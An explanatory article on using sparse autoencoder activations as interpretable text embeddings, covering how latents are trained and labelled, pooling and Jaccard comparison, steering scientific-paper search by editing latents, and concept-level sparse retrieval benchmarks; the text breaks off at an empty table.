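# Sparse autoencoder activations as text embeddings for clustering and retrieval

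## How a sparse autoencoder turns a text into a list of named properties

An embedding model turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, called a text embedding, so that software can compare texts by comparing their vectors. Search engines use embeddings to find passages close to a query, and analysts use them to group large collections of texts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers another way to make an embedding. It is a neural network with one hidden layer that rewrites a language model's internal state as a much longer vector in which few entries are active. A person or a language model can then describe in a few words what each entry stands for. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2026) uses these vectors as embeddings with 65,536 entries, most of which have a short description of a property, such as a topic, a tone or a formatting habit.

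### Why ordinary embeddings group by subject

The embeddings in common use are dense: nearly every number in them is non-zero, and no single number has a meaning of its own. The standard way to compare two of them is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

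In message A, a cook apologises for recommending the wrong knife. In B, a chemistry teacher apologises for a mistake about an acid. In C, a cook writes cheerfully about a new knife. Suppose three numbers were enough to describe each message: one for cooking, one for chemistry, and one for tone, positive for apology and negative for cheer. If subject weighs three times as much as tone, A is (3, 0, 1), B is (0, 3, 1) and C is (3, 0, −1). The cosine similarity is 0.8 between A and C and 0.1 between A and B, so a clustering program groups the two cooks' messages and leaves out the teacher's.

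Someone who cared only about tone could delete the first two numbers, for cooking and chemistry, and compare the third. Real dense embeddings have no such separate numbers. Rotating the three vectors together leaves every cosine between them unchanged but makes each number a blend of cooking, chemistry and tone. The usual training of an embedding model does not favour the readable version over the rotated ones.

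The heavy weight on subject also comes from training. Developers typically train embedding models to give similar vectors to texts that belong together, such as a question and the passage that answers it. A question and its answer almost always share a subject, but they may differ in tone. When Jiang and colleagues used a dense embedding to cluster 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems, the groups were problems about time and distance, money, and counting objects, with no visible influence from how the solutions were written.

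### The two equations

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of activations for each token. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a single neuron's activation usually doesn't identify a property of the text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper suggests this is due to superposition, in which the model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, a particular combination of many neurons. This works as long as only a few properties are present at once.

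An SAE tries to recover those directions. Call the activation vector for one token $x$. The encoder turns it into a longer vector $a$, and the decoder uses $a$ to rebuild $x$:

$$a=\sigma(W_{enc}\,x+b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x}=W_{dec}\,a+b_{dec}$$

Here $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ are matrices of learned weights, $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a simple function applied to the encoder's output. In the early SAEs, $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of $a$ is a latent, and the number of latents is the dictionary width. The decoder matrix holds one direction per latent, so in the second equation the token's activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of these directions, with the latents as weights. Bricken and colleagues expanded 512 neurons into dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents, training on 8 billion activation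 vectors, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 latents most closely. The language model stays frozen throughout, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes for the method in general.

A wider layer alone would not give readable latents, since the network could spread every token over thousands of them. Training therefore has to hold down the number of active latents. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, minimise a loss with two terms:

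$$L(x)=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\alpha\|a\|_1$$

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation vector. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of all latents, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses.

A small example shows why this sum produces sparse activations. Let the activation vector be (1.2, 1.6), and let the dictionary contain three directions of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the vector exactly from the first two, with activations 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with activation 2. The penalty is 2.8$\alpha$ for the pair and 2$\alpha$ for the single latent, so training favours the single latent. Cunningham and colleagues normalise the directions because the network could otherwise reduce the penalty without becoming any sparser, by lengthening a direction and shrinking its activation to match.

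The L1 penalty grows with the size of an activation, so it makes activations slightly too small. In the example, the best activation for the third direction is $2-\alpha/2$ instead of 2. TopK avoids this by building the limit into $\sigma$, which keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so no penalty on size is needed. A variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so one token can use more latents than another while the average stays at $k$. Jiang and colleagues believe that their SAEs, which the company Goodfire trained, use BatchTopK. The resulting codes are very sparse. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) examines SAEs, some with 131,000 latents, in which fewer than 60 latents are non-zero at a time.

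Bricken and colleagues describe one latent that fires on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share is 98% where the activation is strong (above 5) and 25% where the latent is barely active. They looked for an equivalent neuron and found none. The most closely correlated neuron was active on a mixture of non-English languages.

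### How a latent gets its label

Training produces numbered latents without names. A researcher can look up the texts on which latent 3450 fires and see that they are in Arabic script. Doing this by hand for 65,000 latents is impractical, so a language model writes the labels.

Paulo and colleagues ran their SAEs over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they gave a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a short interpretation. One latent fired on phrases such as "will return to", "were forced to retreat" and "quickly circle back", and its label describes words for movement or change, often a return or a reversal. Another model then had to use only the label to pick out the snippets on which the latent fires from a mix of activating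 and non-activating ones. Paulo and colleagues estimated that labeling a million latents costs about $200.

Labels based only on the snippets with the strongest activations tend to be concise but to miss weaker cases, while labels based on snippets spread evenly across all activation strengths can be too broad to mean much.

Jiang and colleagues introduce the non-activating examples earlier. They give their labelling model ten texts on which the latent fires, with the activating tokens marked, and ten on which it does not, and ask for the most specific property that the first ten have and the second ten lack. The contrast helps exclude descriptions that would fit almost any text, but it helps less with properties that often occur together. If a latent fires on apologies and all ten activating examples are customer-service emails, ten random texts without apologies will mostly not be customer-service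 emails either, so both "apology" and "customer-service email" fit the evidence.

Each label belongs to one latent and stays fixed once written. Of the 65,536 latents in Goodfire's SAE, 61,521 came with a label. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the others are missing because Goodfire removed a large share of the harmful ones. How specific a label can be depends partly on dictionary width, because a wider dictionary often replaces one general latent with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Labels also vary in quality. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) call natural-language descriptions potentially vague and inconsistent. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) get better descriptions by letting an agent test and revise its first attempt.

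### From tokens to a whole text

The encoder gives one vector of latents per token, but an embedding needs one vector per text. Jiang and colleagues combine the token vectors by max-pooling, which takes the highest activation of each latent $i$ over all tokens $t$ of the text.

$$v_i=\max_t a_{t,i}$$

The following figures, invented for illustration, show the step for four tokens of message A.

| Token | cooking | knife | apologetic | chemistry |
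|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0 | 0 | 6.1 | 0 |
| wrong | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| knife | 1.5 | 7.2 | 0 | 0 |
| onions | 5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | 5.4 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 0 |
| Binarised | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Taking the mean activation instead of the maximum would dilute a property that appears in only one part of a long text. The mean activation of the apologetic latent over these four tokens is about 2.0. If the same apology opened a 400-token message and nothing else in it sounded apologetic, the mean would fall to about 0.02, while the maximum would still be 6.1. Max-pooling therefore suits properties that a text shows in one place, but it discards how often and where they occur, so one apology and twenty get similar values. Jiang and colleagues list the pooling method among the choices that later work could improve.

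The last row, binarising, is optional. It replaces every non-zero value with 1, which turns the vector into a checklist of the properties present. Jiang and colleagues binarise to cluster texts and to compare how often a property occurs in two collections. They keep the strengths for retrieval, because a text that shows a property strongly should rank higher. Binarising gives even the weakest activations full weight, and these can be wrong. For the Arabic latent in Bricken and colleagues' model, three quarters of the tokens with the faintest activations were not Arabic, and a binarised vector would count them the same as Arabic text.

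### Why the reader model need not be the writer

SAEs come from interpretability research, where they are used to explain the model that produced the activations. An analyst with a pile of documents wants to learn about the documents, and uses the language model only to read them. Jiang and colleagues therefore call it the reader model. They used Llama 3.3 70B, with an SAE on its layer 50, to read answers from Grok-4, GPT-5 and other chatbots, as well as film descriptions, biology abstracts and stories from Reddit. Much of this text was not written by a language model, so there is no writer model to examine.

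Using one reader for every text also makes the vectors comparable. Entry 42 stands for the same property in every text, whoever wrote it, whereas the SAEs of two different models have different dictionaries in a different order. The reader needs to process each text only once. When Jiang and colleagues compared the answers of several frontier models, their SAE pipeline used 3.5 million tokens, including the language-model calls for relabelling and summarising. Two pipelines built on language models without an SAE used 25.3 and 27.5 million because they reprocessed the answers for every comparison.

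The list can contain only properties that the reader model represents and its SAE has found. Goodfire trained this SAE on a million chatbot conversations, so it probably has more latents for the way chat assistants write than for the style of nineteenth-century letters. Some latents, and therefore some entries in the embedding, reflect what the reader model is about to predict more than what the text contains. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. It fires wherever such words are likely to come next, and the inputs that activate it share no simple pattern.

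### Two places to attach the SAE

The SAEs described so far are trained on token-level activations, the hidden states inside a language model. Researchers have also trained SAEs on dense embeddings, for instance to steer search engines. The input $x$ is then the single vector that an embedding model returns for a whole text, so no pooling is needed. The equations stay the same. This approach takes less compute for anyone who already stores dense embeddings, since one pass through a small network converts each of them.

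An SAE on a dense embedding can separate only the information that the embedding model kept when it compressed the text into one vector. If the model dropped the apology in message A, the SAE cannot recover it. An SAE on token activations encodes the word "Sorry" directly, before the whole text is compressed. However, this method requires running a large language model over every document, and its latents describe individual positions in the text, so a later step has to combine them.

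Work on making already trained vectors readable predates the current SAEs. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) trained a sparse autoencoder on GloVe and word2vec, two widely used sets of word vectors with 300 numbers per word, and turned each vector into 1,000 entries between 0 and 1. The words with the highest values in one of the strongest GloVe entries for "internet" included "nhl", "writer", "drama" and "soccer", while those for one of the strongest new entries included "youtube", "myspace", "twitter" and "ads". Human judges found the new vectors much easier to interpret.

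### Comparing two checklists

A binarised SAE embedding is a set of properties, so the natural way to compare two texts is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of properties they share divided by the number that at least one of them has.

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The similarity score runs from 0 for texts with no properties in common to 1 for texts with identical sets. Properties that both texts lack do not count, which matters a great deal with sparse vectors. Suppose three messages each have three active latents out of 65,536: A has cooking, knife and apologetic, B has chemistry, acid and apologetic, and C has cooking, knife and cheerful. A measure that also counted shared absences would score A and B as 99.994% alike and A and C as 99.997% alike, and every pair of short texts would look nearly the same.

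A and B share one of the five latents that occur in either, so their Jaccard similarity, J(A,B), is 0.2. A and C share two of four, so J(A,C) is 0.5. When all latents are used, the SAE embedding pairs the two cooks, as the dense one did, so using sparse vectors does not by itself stop texts from being clustered by subject.

| Latents in use | J(A,B) | J(A,C) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Tone only | 1 | 0 |

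In the second row, the analyst uses the labels to keep only the latents that concern tone, which leaves apologetic for A and B and cheerful for C. J(A,B) is now 1 and J(A,C) is 0, so the apologetic cook is grouped with the apologetic chemist. The analyst has only chosen which columns of the same three vectors to compare, which a dense embedding does not allow.

Text length still affects similarity, because a longer text has more tokens and so activates more latents. If an essay has 900 active latents and a one-line note has 60, all of them among the essay's 900, their Jaccard similarity is only 0.07. Restricting the comparison to a few hundred relevant latents reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

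Anyone can pick out the tone latents by eye when there are only three messages. Jiang and colleagues have 61,521 labels, so they use a dense embedding model to compare each label with a phrase such as "step by step reasoning" and keep the closest few hundred. Dense embeddings are good at matching text by subject, and here the subject of the label is the property the analyst wants. The filter uses only the labels, so it discards a tone latent with a misleading label before the texts are compared.

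## Searching scientific abstracts with adjustable concepts

Someone who searches for papers with dense embeddings can usually change the results only by rewording the query. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the embeddings of paper abstracts and used them to break each query into labelled latents. A searcher can raise or lower one latent and search again. This was one of the first uses of SAEs on dense text embeddings.

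### The embeddings and the SAEs

The collection holds 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts. O'Neill and colleagues embedded each one with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which returns 1,536 numbers per text, and trained separate SAEs for the two fields. Each abstract supplies only one training vector, so these SAEs had far less training data than SAEs trained on token activations. O'Neill and colleagues found their small dictionaries adequate for two narrow fields but estimated that general text would need at least two to three times as many latents.

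All the SAEs use TopK, with between 16 and 128 active latents per abstract and widths from 3,072 to 12,288. Most of the analysis concerns three of them.

| SAE | Active latents per abstract | Dictionary width | Error, astrophysics | Error, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE16 | 16 | 3,072 | 0.226 | 0.228 |
| SAE32 | 32 | 6,144 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| SAE64 | 64 | 9,216 | 0.118 | 0.124 |

The error is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt embeddings, divided by the squared error of always guessing the average embedding. An error of 0 means a perfect copy, and 1 means no better than guessing the average. SAE64 therefore recovers about 88% of the variation among the astrophysics embeddings from 64 active latents. The largest SAE, with 128 active latents and a width of 12,288, has an error of 0.094. Adding active latents reduces the error more than adding width. Starting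 from SAE16 on astrophysics, quadrupling the active latents cuts the error by 37%, while quadrupling the dictionary width cuts it by 14%.

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the sparse vectors keep the meaning of the embeddings, but their evidence is this reconstruction error. They left testing the rebuilt embeddings on MTEB, a standard benchmark for embedding models, for later work. The missing 12% could matter for search if it includes details that distinguish papers on the same subject.

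### Labels for whole abstracts

GPT-4o wrote a label of one to eight words for each latent after comparing the five abstracts that activated it most strongly with random abstracts that did not activate it. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then used the label to judge six other abstracts one at a time, three of which activated the latent. It rated its confidence for each from −1 (certainly inactive) to +1 (certainly active). The label's score is the Pearson correlation between these ratings and whether the latent was actually active. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and guessing gives about 0.

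The median score was between 0.85 and 0.98 for astrophysics and between 0.65 and 0.71 for machine learning. Smaller SAEs scored higher, probably because their latents cover broader topics that are easier to name. The test is lenient because its non-activating abstracts are drawn at random from the whole field. A label such as "X-ray reflection spectra" has to separate those papers from unrelated astrophysics, but not from other work on X-ray spectra. Each latent's score is also noisy because it is based on only six abstracts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* (Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024) reports higher scores than SAEs on language-model activations achieve, but predicting which abstracts within one field match a label is probably easier than predicting which tokens in web text do.

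Most of the labels name subjects, such as the cosmic microwave background or Gibbs sampling, a statistical method, but some describe a kind of argument or a style of writing. The astrophysics latent labelled "Critique or refutation of theories" fires most strongly on three papers with different subjects: one on what follows if string theory lacks a certain kind of solution, one reporting no evidence for an expected pattern in star clusters, and one ruling out a candidate for dark matter. O'Neill and colleagues also found a latent for humorous writing. A dense embedding therefore keeps some information about how a text is written.

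### Feature families

To see how latents change with dictionary size, O'Neill and colleagues matched each latent in a larger SAE to the latent in a smaller one with the closest decoder direction. In an example of feature splitting, all three astrophysics SAEs have a latent for periodic signals, but only SAE64 adds one for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars, which are galaxies with a bright jet pointing towards Earth. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that other matches come from similar abbreviations. SAE64 has latents for Lyman Break Galaxies (LBG) and for Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi (LTB) models of the universe, and the closest latent to both in the smaller SAEs represents Luminous Blue Variables (LBV), a type of star.

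Latents within a single SAE also differ in how general they are. O'Neill and colleagues call a general "parent" latent and the narrower "child" latents that fire alongside it a feature family. They build the families from the abstracts on which latents fire together, using only latents whose labels score at least 0.8. For each pair of latents $i$ and $j$, they compute

$$C_{ij}=\frac{\text{number of abstracts on which } i \text{ and } j \text{ both fire}}{\text{number of abstracts on which } i \text{ fires}}$$

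As an invented example, suppose the periodicity latent fires on 2,000 abstracts, the blazar latent fires on 100, and both fire on 90. The value is 0.9 when $i$ is the blazar latent and 0.045 when $i$ is the periodicity latent. Nearly every abstract on blazar oscillations is about periodicity, which is a much broader topic.

The method drops values below 0.1 and then links the latents in a maximum spanning tree, which keeps the strongest links that connect them without forming a loop. Each link points from the latent that fires more often to the one that fires less often. A latent with no link pointing to it is a parent, and its family contains every latent that can be reached from it by following the links. O'Neill and colleagues then remove the parents and rebuild the tree, for a total of three rounds, to find smaller families inside the large ones. They discard near-duplicate families,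 defined as those with a Jaccard similarity above 0.6.

One family of latents in the astrophysics SAE64 covers the machine-learning methods that astronomers use. The table lists all eight members, each with the closest latent from the SAE trained on machine-learning papers. To check whether two matched latents mean the same thing, O'Neill and colleagues gave the astrophysics latent the machine-learning latent's label and scored it again. The last column gives the resulting change in the Pearson score.

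| Astrophysics latent | Closest machine-learning latent | Cosine similarity | Change in label score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | CNNs and Applications | 0.39 | −0.17 |
| Generative Adversarial Networks | Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) | 0.61 | 0 |
| Transformers | Transformer architectures and applications | 0.50 | 0 |
| Artificial Neural Networks | Artificial Neural Networks (ANNs) | 0.64 | 0 |
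| Artificial Intelligence | AI applications in diverse domains | 0.61 | +0.02 |
| Automation and Machine Learning | Automation in computational processes | 0.90 | −0.47 |
| Gaussian Processes | Gaussian Processes in Machine Learning | 0.59 | +0.03 |
| Regression analysis | Regression techniques and applications | 0.81 | −0.01 |

Six of the eight labels transfer almost without loss. The label that transfers worst belongs to the automation pair, although its directions are the most similar. Elsewhere in the two dictionaries, O'Neill and colleagues found ten pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 but little shared meaning, such as "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and "Subgraphs and their representations". The labelling prompt may explain this, because it calls for concepts highly specific to the field. A latent for parts of a larger structure would then get an astronomical label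 in one SAE and a mathematical label in the other.

Families typically have five to seven members. In the astrophysics SAE16, a child fires together with its parent about 11 times as often as with the other children, which fits a general concept with separate subtopics. In the machine-learning SAE64, the ratio is only 1.2, so the hierarchy is weak. Between 23% and 41% of latents belong to a family that a short description fits well. O'Neill and colleagues consider most of the low-scoring families spurious. The families group latents, and the study did not cluster the abstracts.

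### Steering a query by editing one latent

O'Neill and colleagues built SAErch.ai, a web application that shows a query's strongest latents as sliders. Their example query is "measurable signatures of stochasticity in star formation in galaxies". A steered search has five steps.

1. The embedding model turns the query into a vector $x$ of 1,536 numbers.
2. The SAE encodes $x$ into a few dozen active latents. For this query they include "Star formation and related processes" and "Stochastic processes in astrophysics", but also "Signature change in cosmology" and "Measure problem in cosmology".
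3. The searcher moves a slider. Setting "Signature change in cosmology" to zero makes sense here, because that label refers to the geometry of spacetime and probably appears only because the query contains the word "signatures". The searcher can also add a latent that the query lacks, such as "Energy extraction from rotating black holes".
4. The decoder turns the edited latents back into a vector of 1,536 numbers.
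5. The search engine ranks the abstracts by their cosine similarity to the new vector. The stored embeddings of the abstracts stay as they are.

The decoder is linear, so changing latent $i$ by an amount $\delta$ has a simple effect. If $w_i$ is the decoder direction of that latent and $\hat{x}$ the rebuilt query, then the new query and its match with an abstract $d$ are

$$\hat{x}'=\hat{x}+\delta w_i, \qquad \hat{x}'\cdot d=\hat{x}\cdot d+\delta\,(w_i\cdot d)$$

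Suppose abstract A scores 0.60 against the original query and abstract B scores 0.55, and their components along $w_i$ are 0.05 and 0.25 respectively. Raising the latent by 0.5 increases A's score to 0.625 and B's to 0.675, so B now ranks above A. The edit changes the score of every abstract with a nonzero component along $w_i$, even those on which the latent does not fire.

Strong edits also have side effects. When O'Neill and colleagues passed an edited vector back through the encoder, other latents had changed as well. The encoder detects a latent along one direction and the decoder adds it along another, and in the machine-learning SAE64 the average cosine similarity between the two is only 0.57. They tried to correct this with a few steps of gradient descent, adjusting all the latents to make the re-encoded vector match the intended one. This reduced the error when they switched a latent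 on but not when they switched one off.

### Testing the control

O'Neill and colleagues ran the test on 50 real literature queries from each field. For each query, they retrieved the ten closest papers, then set one randomly chosen active latent to zero and raised an unrelated one to a value between 0 and 5. They used only latents whose labels scored above 0.9. A language model saw the result lists from before and after the edit and picked, from five options, the concepts that had gained or lost weight. Its accuracy measures how precisely the edit changed the results. As a baseline, another language model rewrote the query in plain English to make the same change.

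A drastic edit is easy to recognise but may lose the original question, so the comparison holds fidelity fixed, measured as the cosine similarity between the original and edited query embeddings. At a similarity of 0.75, editing latents gave about 20% higher accuracy than rewriting the query, and it was also more accurate at the other similarity levels. A workshop version of the work, *Steering semantic search with interpretable features from sparse autoencoders* by Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, reports an advantage of about 10%, with overall retrieval quality maintained. The smaller figure is safer to rely on.

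Part of the advantage probably comes from how fidelity is measured. Rewording a sentence shifts its embedding in many incidental ways, while editing two latents shifts it only in the intended way. The accuracy figure shows that an observer can tell which concept changed, but not that a searcher finds more useful papers, because O'Neill and colleagues chose the edits at random rather than letting people with a question choose them.

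They also adjusted whole families of latents at once. This was about as accurate as adjusting single latents, but it beat rewriting only when lowering a family. They suggest that removing a topic requires removing all its subtopics, whereas adding a general topic does not require adding every subtopic.

### What later work changed

Later studies kept the adjustable concepts and improved the training and the tests. *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (2024) adds a training loss that keeps the sparse vectors effective for search. *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) measures search quality directly on standard collections. In two dense retrievers, steering the latents improved results more consistently than adding generated text to the query, but steering too strongly sharply reduced quality.

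Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same method to 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences and another embedding model, E5. When they set the latent "Industrial Safety" to zero for a query about updated safety guidelines for machinery operators, the top result fell to ninth place and sentences about changed rules rose, such as one on rest breaks for drivers. Their evidence for steering consists of examples like this one. Another latent fires on the football club Ajax, a ship named Ajax and the Greek hero, so here too some latents respond to a word rather than its meaning.

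O'Neill and colleagues infer families from joint firing alone, counting a latent as firing whenever its activation is above zero. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives evidence that joint firing is necessary for a parent-child relation but does not prove one. In one example, a child latent stood for a different concept from its siblings and qualified only because the parent had a faint, spurious activation.

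## Sparse codes inside web and medical search models

O'Neill and colleagues left open whether rebuilt embeddings still find the right papers. Other groups tested this on dense retrievers, which are embedding models that match queries with passages. The usual test collection is MS MARCO, Microsoft's set of search queries and 8.8 million web passages, with labels showing which passages answer which queries.

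Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over queries of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, so a query whose first relevant result is in position 4 scores 0.25. In MRR@10, a query scores zero if no relevant result is in the top ten. nDCG@10 measures how well the top ten results are ordered, with more credit for highly relevant passages near the top, and equals 1 for a perfect order. Recall@1000 is the share of relevant passages that appear in the first thousand results.

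### How much search accuracy survives

An SAE can rebuild embeddings well and still disturb a ranking. If two passages score 0.81 and 0.80 against a query, an error of 0.01 in each score is enough to swap them. In *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, Kang, Wang and Xiong therefore train their TopK SAEs with a second loss term, which compares the scores before and after reconstruction. They turn the scores $f(q,d)$ of a query $q$ against a set of passages into probabilities and penalise any change in them, where hats mark the rebuilt embeddings:

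$$P(q,d)=\frac{e^{f(q,d)}}{\sum_{d'}e^{f(q,d')}},\qquad L_{KL}=\sum_{q,d}P(q,d)\,\log\frac{P(q,d)}{P(\hat q,\hat d)}$$

The original embeddings of the embedding model BGE reach an MRR of 0.361 on MS MARCO, and embeddings rebuilt from 128 active latents reach 0.346. Searching directly with the latents, by taking the dot product of two sparse vectors, gives 0.331, compared with 0.276 for an SAE trained without the extra term. On datasets from BEIR, a benchmark of search tasks from many fields, the latents score 0.298 and the original embeddings score 0.370. Searching with the latents instead of the original embeddings therefore lowers the score by 8% on MS MARCO, the training collection, and by 19% on the BEIR datasets.

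Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained SAEs on another dense retriever, SimLM, with plain reconstruction error as the objective. They used all the MS MARCO passages plus half a million queries as training data. Their dictionaries have 24,576 latents, 32 for each of SimLM's 768 dimensions. They also tested on the 2019 and 2020 query sets of the TREC Deep Learning track (TREC DL), which use the same passages.

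| Active latents | Reconstruction error | MRR@10, MS MARCO | nDCG@10, TREC DL 2019 | nDCG@10, TREC DL 2020 | Intruder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimLM | 0 | 0.411 | 0.714 | 0.697 | 0.46 |
| 32 | 0.190 | 0.328 | 0.589 | 0.582 | 0.86 |
| 48 | 0.164 | 0.338 | 0.624 | 0.613 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.146 | 0.347 | 0.640 | 0.608 | 0.81 |
| 128 | 0.107 | 0.371 | 0.664 | 0.629 | 0.76 |

With 128 active latents, the SAE misses about 11% of the variation among the embeddings, and MRR@10 falls by 10%. Recall@1000 falls only from 0.986 to 0.980. The right passage is still among the candidates but often ranks a few places lower, which suggests that the missing detail distinguishes passages on the same subject. When Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other retrievers, nDCG@10 on the 2019 queries fell by 13% and 14%.

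The last column shows that latents become less interpretable as accuracy improves. For each latent, a language model received the nine passages that activate it most strongly and one random passage that does not activate it, and had to pick out the random one. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The model succeeded 86% of the time when 32 latents were active and 76% when 128 were, compared with 46% for SimLM's own dimensions.

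### Latents in place of words in the index

Conventional search engines use an inverted index, which stores a list of the documents that contain each word. The engine reads only the lists for the words in the query, which is fast because a query has few words and most words occur in few documents. Dense embeddings have too few zeros for such lists to help, but SAE embeddings are mostly zeros. Each latent can have a list of the passages on which it fires, so an engine can look up a "pregnancy milestones" latent as it would look up the word "pregnancy".

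Park and colleagues call this concept-level sparse retrieval (CL-SR). Their scoring rule adapts BM25, the standard formula for ranking by words, and puts activations where BM25 has word counts. Write $z_{q,i}$ and $z_{d,i}$ for the activation of latent $i$ on the query and the passage. The score adds up the latents that the two share:

$$s(q,d)=\sum_{i\in q\cap d} f_q(i)\,f_d(i)\,\log\frac{|D|}{1+n_i}$$

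$$f_q(i)=\frac{z_{q,i}(1+k_2)}{z_{q,i}+k_2},\qquad f_d(i)=\frac{z_{d,i}(1+k_1)}{z_{d,i}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{\|z_d\|_1}{\text{average}}\right)}$$

The collection has $|D|$ passages, and latent $i$ fires on $n_i$ of them. The logarithm, called inverse document frequency (IDF), gives rare latents more weight. Among 8.8 million passages, a latent that fires on half of them gets a weight of 0.7, and one that fires on 8,800 gets 6.9. The fractions limit how much one strong activation can contribute. The SAE with 32 active latents uses $k_1=0.6$. At that setting, raising an activation from 1 to 5 in a passage with average total activation raises $f_d$ only from 1 to 1.43, and $f_d$ can never exceed 1.6. The last part of $f_d$ lowers the scores of passages with unusually large total activation.

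IDF weighting can change which latents score highest. For a passage about prices and wages in the 1960s, it lowers the latent "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" from 4.94 to 0.00 and raises "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" from 0.90 to 5.80. Without IDF, MRR@10 drops by 14% for the larger version of CL-SR and by a fifth for the smaller one.

The strongest word-based competitors use learned sparse retrieval, in which a neural network assigns each text its index entries and their weights. The best-known family, SPLADE, uses the layer with which the language model BERT predicts missing words. At each token $i$, that layer gives a score $v_{ij}$ to every entry $j$ in a vocabulary of 30,522 words and word pieces. SPLADE then max-pools over tokens, just as with latents, to get each entry's weight, $w_j=\max_i\log(1+\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{ij}))$. A passage that mentions only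 "uterus" can therefore also get an entry for "womb". Developers train the model on queries and relevant passages, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero.

CL-SR Efficient uses the SAE with 32 active latents and indexes at most 24 per passage, while CL-SR Max uses the SAE with 128 active latents and indexes at most 65. In the table, docT5query runs BM25 on passages after a language model has added likely queries to them. Search times are per query on a CPU.

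| System | MRR@10, MS MARCO | nDCG@10, TREC DL 2019 | nDCG@10, TREC DL 2020 | Index size | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.183 | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.67 GB | not given |
| docT5query | 0.277 | 0.626 | 0.607 | 0.98 GB | not given |
| SPLADE-max | 0.340 | 0.683 | 0.671 | 2.60 GB | 164 ms |
| CL-SR Efficient | 0.343 | 0.643 | 0.593 | 0.57 GB | 118 ms |
| CL-SR Max | 0.368 | 0.686 | 0.634 | 1.27 GB | 154 ms |
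| SimLM (dense) | 0.411 | 0.714 | 0.697 | 26.0 GB | 924 ms |

CL-SR Max scores 0.368, against 0.371 for the reconstructed embeddings, so replacing cosine similarity with an index loses almost no retrieval quality beyond what the SAE has already lost. It needs a twentieth of SimLM's storage but is faster only on a CPU, since SimLM takes 5.6 ms on a GPU.

The lead over SPLADE is less certain. Park and colleagues tuned $k_1$, $b$ and $k_2$ on the same MS MARCO queries used for the first column of results, and SPLADE is clearly ahead on the 2020 queries. They left out the newer, distilled SPLADE models, which they acknowledge are stronger, because those models' advantage comes from heavier training. They also trained the SAE on the same passages they later searched.

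CL-SR's advantage over word-based systems is largest when the query and the answer use different words. BM25 fails to put the right passage in its top 1,000 results for 988 of the 6,980 MS MARCO test queries. On these 988 queries, SPLADE has an MRR@10 of 0.106, CL-SR Max 0.143 and SimLM 0.185. One of them is about when the "womb" rises above the pelvis, while the answer uses the word "uterus". The query and answer share the latents "Uterine anatomy and health significance" and "Pregnancy milestones and fetal development anxieties".

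### Retrievers that use an SAE as their vocabulary

CL-SR can't recover information the dense retriever lost when it compressed a passage into one vector. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply the SAE earlier, to the retriever's vectors for individual tokens. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents, 16 of them active per token, on educational web text without any search data. For each text, they sum each latent's activations over all tokens, take the square root and pass the result to BM25. They found that summing worked slightly better than max-pooling, probably because a latent that fires repeatedly is a sign of a passage's main topic. Jiang and colleagues used max-pooling to catch properties that appear in one place, which matters less for this task.

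The scores below are average nDCG@10 over the 15 datasets in BEIR. Ordinary BM25 scores 0.419, and SPLADE-v3, a recent model of that family, scores 0.502.

| Model | Its own scoring | BM25 over its latents |
|---|---|---|
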